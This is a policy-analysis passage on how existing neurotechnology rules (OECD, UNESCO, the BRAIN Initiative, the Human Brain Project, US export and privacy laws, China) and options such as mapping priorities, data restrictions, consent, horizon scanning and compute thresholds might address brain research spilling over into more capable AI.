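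## Existing neurotechnology rules and alternatives to project review

Since 2018, international bodies, governments and one very large research project have produced principles, laws and proposals for neurotechnology, meaning tools that record or alter what a nervous system does. Most aim to stop anyone from reading, manipulating or harming people's brains. Some provisions come close to covering spillover, but they don't cover a company that uses published brain research to build better AI.

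### International principles

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the first international standard for neurotechnology in 2019, and 39 countries had signed up to it by April 2024, according to the OECD's *Neurotechnology Toolkit* (2024). The standard, called the *Recommendation of the Council on Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology* (2019), contains nine principles. The last is that governments, researchers and companies should "anticipate and monitor the potential unintended use and/or misuse of neurotechnology".

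Read literally, that could include training AI on recordings from a medical implant, but the examples that follow are surveillance, manipulation and interference with people's decisions. The OECD also defines neurotechnology as tools for the nervous systems of "natural persons", which covers tools to "emulate" a person's brain but not a fly or mouse connectome. Another principle supports a culture of "open science", with shared systems for storing and exchanging data, so a funder who wanted to keep a dataset from AI developers could find one principle in favour and another against.

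The member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a second standard in November 2025. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that countries can use as a basis for their own policies. A summary by three national commissions for UNESCO covers privacy, consent, children, workplaces and consumer products such as earbuds with neural sensors. The summary has no clause on using brain research to improve AI, and it encourages governments to fund more medical neurotechnology.

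Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* describes the nearest provision, which says that governments should evaluate the effects of neurotechnologies over their whole life cycle. A government could choose to include effects on AI in that evaluation. Such guidance sometimes leads to law. Inside Privacy notes that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired the European Union's AI Act.

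The US government's BRAIN Initiative has had ethics principles since 2018, including one that tells neuroscientists to "attend to possible malign uses" of their tools. This doesn't clearly cover a company that uses a published finding to improve its chatbot, because that isn't malign in the ordinary sense. The principles are also only advice. *Neurotechnology Governance in the United States* (Cabrera, Evereteze and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight American policy documents on neurotechnology and found that just one, a Colorado privacy law, had legal force.

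### The Human Brain Project's definition

The Human Brain Project came closest to treating brain-inspired AI as a hazard. It ran from 2013 to 2023, with about €400 million from the EU and more than 500 scientists and engineers. EU rules required its research to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications". This requirement doesn't prevent spillover into commercial AI, which is a civil application.

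The project's ethics team thought the distinction between civil and military research was too crude, and in December 2018 it published an opinion with a wider definition of research of concern. This could include "brain inspired developments in information and communication technologies" if people might use them for political, security, intelligence or military purposes in ways that threaten the public (quoted in Ulnicane, 2020, *The governance of dual-use research in the EU*).

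Under that definition, an algorithm from the cortex would be of concern if an army might use it to pick targets. The same algorithm in a general-purpose assistant would probably not be, although that distinction is hard to maintain when armies can buy the assistant too. The opinion doesn't address the worry that AI might become dangerous just by becoming more capable. One of the project's divisions worked on brain-inspired computing, so better computers were among the project's goals.

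Some of the opinion's reasoning also applies to spillover. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Limits of Dual Use*, written while the ethics team was preparing the opinion, predicted that brain mapping would lead to "smarter" algorithms for tasks such as recognising faces in video. It also argued that rules about researchers' intentions can't prevent others from later putting harmless research to hostile use. The opinion accordingly urged the EU to look beyond intentions and to set up an advisory body for research with political, security, intelligence or military potential. But the team ran into the same conflict as the OECD. According to Research Professional News, the team thinks open science makes it hard to manage how people apply brain research.

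### American export controls and privacy laws

In 2018 the US Commerce Department named BCIs among the emerging technologies whose export it might restrict. In October 2021 it asked the public twelve questions about them (Federal Register, 2021). In the seventh, it asked how progress in AI might affect BCIs, "or vice versa". That is a rare official question about spillover, but the department mainly wanted to know whether BCIs could give the United States or an adversary a military or intelligence advantage.

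Companies and researchers had already warned that broad export controls would hold back medical work and drive projects abroad, and they repeated the warning at a conference in February 2023. Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Officials, Advocates Warn BIS Against BCI Tech Export Controls* (2023) quotes Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, as saying, "People not born in the U.S. built this industry." Controls could restrict work even within one laboratory, because American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague there as an export.

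The consultation doesn't appear to have produced any control specific to BCIs. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) was still gathering views more than four years after first raising the idea. A control would not have covered the main way brain research reaches AI companies, which is through publication, because American export rules generally exempt published research.

Privacy laws cover a different part of the problem. In October 2025, no U.S. federal law dealt specifically with neural data, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. Senators Propose "MIND Act" to Study and Recommend National Standards* (2025). Alston & Bird's *Unlocking the MIND Act* lists four states that had passed laws on it: California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana. These laws give people some control over data from their own nervous systems. They don't cover animal data or published findings,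 and companies can still train AI on recordings from people who consent.

The U.S. Congress' proposed *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025* (2025), or MIND Act, goes further, but it would only require a study. The bill would give the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, $10 million and a year to report on neural data. The commission would have to consider separate consent for using people's data in "computational models of the brain". It would also have to assess how agencies could decide whether some "exports, public releases, or commercial uses of neurotechnologies" need restrictions, including when companies combine them with AI.

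That last provision could lead an American agency to ask whether some brain technology should stay unpublished. But the bill is about privacy, manipulation and national security, and doesn't mention the danger of more capable AI. It went to a Senate committee in September 2025 and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

### China's plans

China's science ministry issued ethics guidelines for BCI research in February 2024. They deal mainly with safety, consent and privacy, and favour devices that restore lost abilities over those that enhance healthy people. China's national brain project, which began in 2021, has brain-inspired AI as one of its main goals, alongside basic research and the treatment of brain disease. The project therefore aims for AI advances that would be a side effect of brain research elsewhere.

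Ulnicane counts seven large brain initiatives, in the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, China and Australia, and notes that they work under very different rules. If one of them held back its findings to slow AI, the other six could still release theirs.

### What made agreement on mirror life possible

Biologists have shown that scientists can turn against a line of research years before anyone could complete it. In December 2024, 38 of them warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not control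 it either. It could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

Nobody could build such a bacterium, and the group thought it was at least ten years away. Some of its members had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal. The group recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, and that funders refuse to support attempts, unless strong new evidence showed the danger was small. The US policy of July 2026 restricts federal funding for such work.

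Several things made this easier than an agreement about brain research would be:

| | Mirror bacteria | The cortex's learning rule | A human brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people say what to avoid? | Yes, a living mirror cell | Only vaguely until someone finds it | Yes, roughly |
| How many groups might get there? | A few | Any of thousands of laboratories | A few |
| What would patients lose? | Little, because chemists can make mirror molecules for drugs without a living cell | Possible treatments for dementia, stroke and epilepsy | Little at present |
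| Who would profit from going ahead? | Almost nobody | AI companies | Perhaps a few companies |
| Do experts agree on the danger? | Largely | No | No |

The evidence was also easier to check. A technical report of about 300 pages accompanied the warning, and immunologists and ecologists could look for mistakes in it because they already knew how immune systems and predators of bacteria work. Nobody could write an equivalent report on the cortex's learning rule, because the rule's effect on AI depends on what it turns out to be.

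Human brain emulation looks much more like mirror life. A few funders could agree not to run a human emulation, with little effect on medical research. But this wouldn't satisfy the critic of emulation research, who fears the partial results along the way. Mirror biologists have a milder version of that problem. They disagree about whether to stop short of a mirror ribosome, a molecular machine that could produce large quantities of mirror proteins. It would be useful for making drugs but would also bring a mirror cell closer.

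### Choosing which circuits to map first

Brain researchers are unlikely to agree on research they won't do, but a few large funders could still influence the order of discoveries. Whole-brain maps of mammals cost tens of millions of dollars each, so funders such as NIH and Wellcome strongly influence which ones get made. If they accept Byrnes's argument that inborn drives matter more for safety, they could fund maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem before maps of the cortex.

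A funder could map regions such as the hypothalamus before the cortex without needing a panel to judge thousands of proposals or labeling anyone's results as dangerous. It could justify this order on medical grounds alone, because the hypothalamus matters for obesity and sleep disorders. This would delay people who study the cortex. If a facility mapped one region a year and moved the cortex from first place to fourth, they would get their map three years later, though total spending would stay the same.

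Such a choice has limited influence, however. The five-brain programme that IFP published would cost $30 million a year, about 0.15% of the very roughly $20 billion the world spends on neuroscience annually. Flourish can study the cortex whatever public funders decide. The order in which maps are made would also have little effect on a study of memory loss that found the learning rule through ordinary experiments on mice. This option is cheap, but it works only if the most important discoveries depend on large public maps.

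### Releasing data in stages

Laboratories, funders and journals could also attach conditions to existing data. They could delay release, make users promise not to train general-purpose AI on the data, or keep it on a server where approved researchers can run analyses without downloading the files. The OECD already recommends access agreements, where appropriate, to protect information about people's brains.

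Each condition has a weakness. A one-year delay holds up biologists as well as AI developers. A promise binds honest companies, but it is hard to tell whether a finished AI model was trained on a particular dataset. A secure server gives the most control, but somebody has to run it and vet the users, and tracing software or large simulations may be awkward to run there.

Restricted data is much more likely to leak when many people have copies. Suppose each person with a copy has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others (an invented figure). With 20 people, the chance that it stays private for the year is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. With 500 people, it is below 1%. Restrictions therefore suit a small, new set of recordings much better than a map that a whole field relies on. They also come too late for the fly maps, which anyone can already download.

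Even perfect control of the data would not stop a programmer from reading about a learning rule in a published paper. To prevent that, a journal would have to withhold the main finding, which would be harder than leaving details out of the bird flu papers.

### Asking patients about AI training

Without waiting for a new law, implant companies and research ethics committees could ask patients whether their recordings may be used to train AI. They would need to add a question to the consent form and keep the recordings of people who refuse separate. This option would take the fewest resources, and it is worth doing for the patients' sake even if spillover turns out to be harmless.

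The MIND Act's phrase "computational models of the brain" would cover a digital twin and perhaps a shared decoder. It might not cover a chatbot tuned on the same recordings, because a chatbot isn't a model of the brain. The bill's other suggestion, to limit companies to purposes they have clearly disclosed, would cover the chatbot. A good form would ask separately about improving implants and about training AI for anything else.

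Requiring consent would still do little to slow AI, because if 70% of patients agreed, a developer would have 70% of the recordings. The monkey recordings that improved a simulated arm needed no patient's permission, and neither did the fly maps. Consent would matter most if recordings from a few patients became very valuable, because each refusal would then remove a noticeable share of the data.

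### Scanning the field regularly

A panel could monitor published neuroscience research instead of judging proposals. The OECD already wants advisory bodies to have the expertise for "horizon scanning", and a science academy or a government AI safety institute could organise the panel. Neuroscientists and AI engineers would meet every six months, read new results and pay for tests of the most relevant ones. They might compare a learning method from the brain with the standard one, or repeat the fly-wiring experiments with larger networks.

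Twenty experts working ten days for each meeting, at $1,500 a day, would cost $600,000 a year, plus computing for the tests. Patients would not have to wait for the panel's approval, and the panel would judge existing results instead of proposals.

The drawback is that the panel would usually learn of a discovery at the same time as everyone else. Ulnicane describes this general difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people know too little about a technology to regulate it, and later it is too established to change. Meeting often would help a regulator act soon after the evidence appears, but the regulator couldn't take back a published learning rule. The panel would also miss secret work at companies.

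The panel would have to work quickly. The Human Brain Project's opinion took several years of reports, workshops and public consultation, and AI can change enormously in that time. The panel would also need someone to act on its advice. Issues in Science and Technology points out that voluntary ethics efforts have not proved able to redirect a line of research, let alone end one. Regulators could agree in advance on what they would do if, for example, a brain-derived method trained a model as well as the standard one with a tenth of the computing power.

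A scan, like a review, could draw attention to important findings, but probably less than a list of flagged grants would, because AI companies could already read the papers the scan covers.

### Regulating AI where companies build it

Governments could also regulate the resulting AI systems instead of the neuroscience research. A learning rule can't do anything dangerous until somebody builds it into a capable system. Testers can then examine what the system does, whether the idea came from brain research, mathematics or another AI. This would cover AI that draws on the fly map, the speech implant or the memory study, without a reviewer having to predict which of them would matter.

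The burden would fall mainly on AI developers, who stand to profit, and on people who would have to wait longer for useful AI. Patients would still get their implants on time, except any whose treatment relied on a regulated AI system.

This works only if the rules for AI are good enough. They would have to cover systems that a company uses internally as well as those it sells, and a country with strict rules would still be exposed to systems built elsewhere. Testing also can't restore lost time for safety research. Someone who thinks safety researchers need another ten years would be unhappy about a brain research discovery that left them five, even if every developer followed the rules. But ordinary AI research shortens that time too, and rules for developers are the only option here that addresses advances from both kinds of research.

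### If brain-like AI needs little computing power

Many rules and proposals for AI use computing power to decide which systems need attention, because it is easy to measure and large amounts are hard to hide. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If AI developers learned how the brain runs on so little energy, they might train a dangerous system well below any such threshold.

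A rough calculation shows that this objection is serious. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second would probably be enough to match what a human brain does, given the right software. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain would perform about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years (about 10⁹ seconds), which is a tenth of the EU's threshold.

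An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10²⁴ operations would take about 700,000 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost $1.4 million. A thousand chips would finish in a month.

| Operations a second to match a brain | Operations in 30 years | Compared with the EU threshold | Cost of renting chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | a thousandth | $14,000 |
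| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | a tenth | $1.4 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | ten times higher | $140 million |

These estimates are much lower than those for a whole brain emulation, because an emulation has to reproduce the biology, while a learning algorithm only has to do the same job. They are probably too low for the first team. A baby's brain starts with a structure that evolution produced, and the team would have to find a substitute by trial and error. If that took a hundred full training runs, the middle estimate would rise to $140 million. But once the team had published its design, anyone could copy it for the price of one run.

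Computing power would still limit how much such a system could do. On the middle estimate, one copy working at human speed needs two or three chips, so a million copies need about 2.5 million chips. A small group could run one copy as a researcher that works without breaks, but only a very rich company or a government could run a million. Large developers would also adopt the efficient method and would probably build the most powerful systems with it. Rules that apply to those companies because of their size or their systems' capabilities would still work.

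Thresholds based on computing power will need to change even without new discoveries about the brain. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it falls tenfold in a little over two years. A discovery about the brain could cause the same fall suddenly, leaving regulators much less time to adjust.

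The EU already has a partial answer. Its Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training stayed below the threshold, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to such a model. That would help with a company regulators know about, but not with a few people who had copied a published method using rented chips, unless the firms renting out the chips had to check what their customers were training. Regulators would have to introduce such checks before the method spread, so they would need early warning from people who follow both neuroscience and AI closely.
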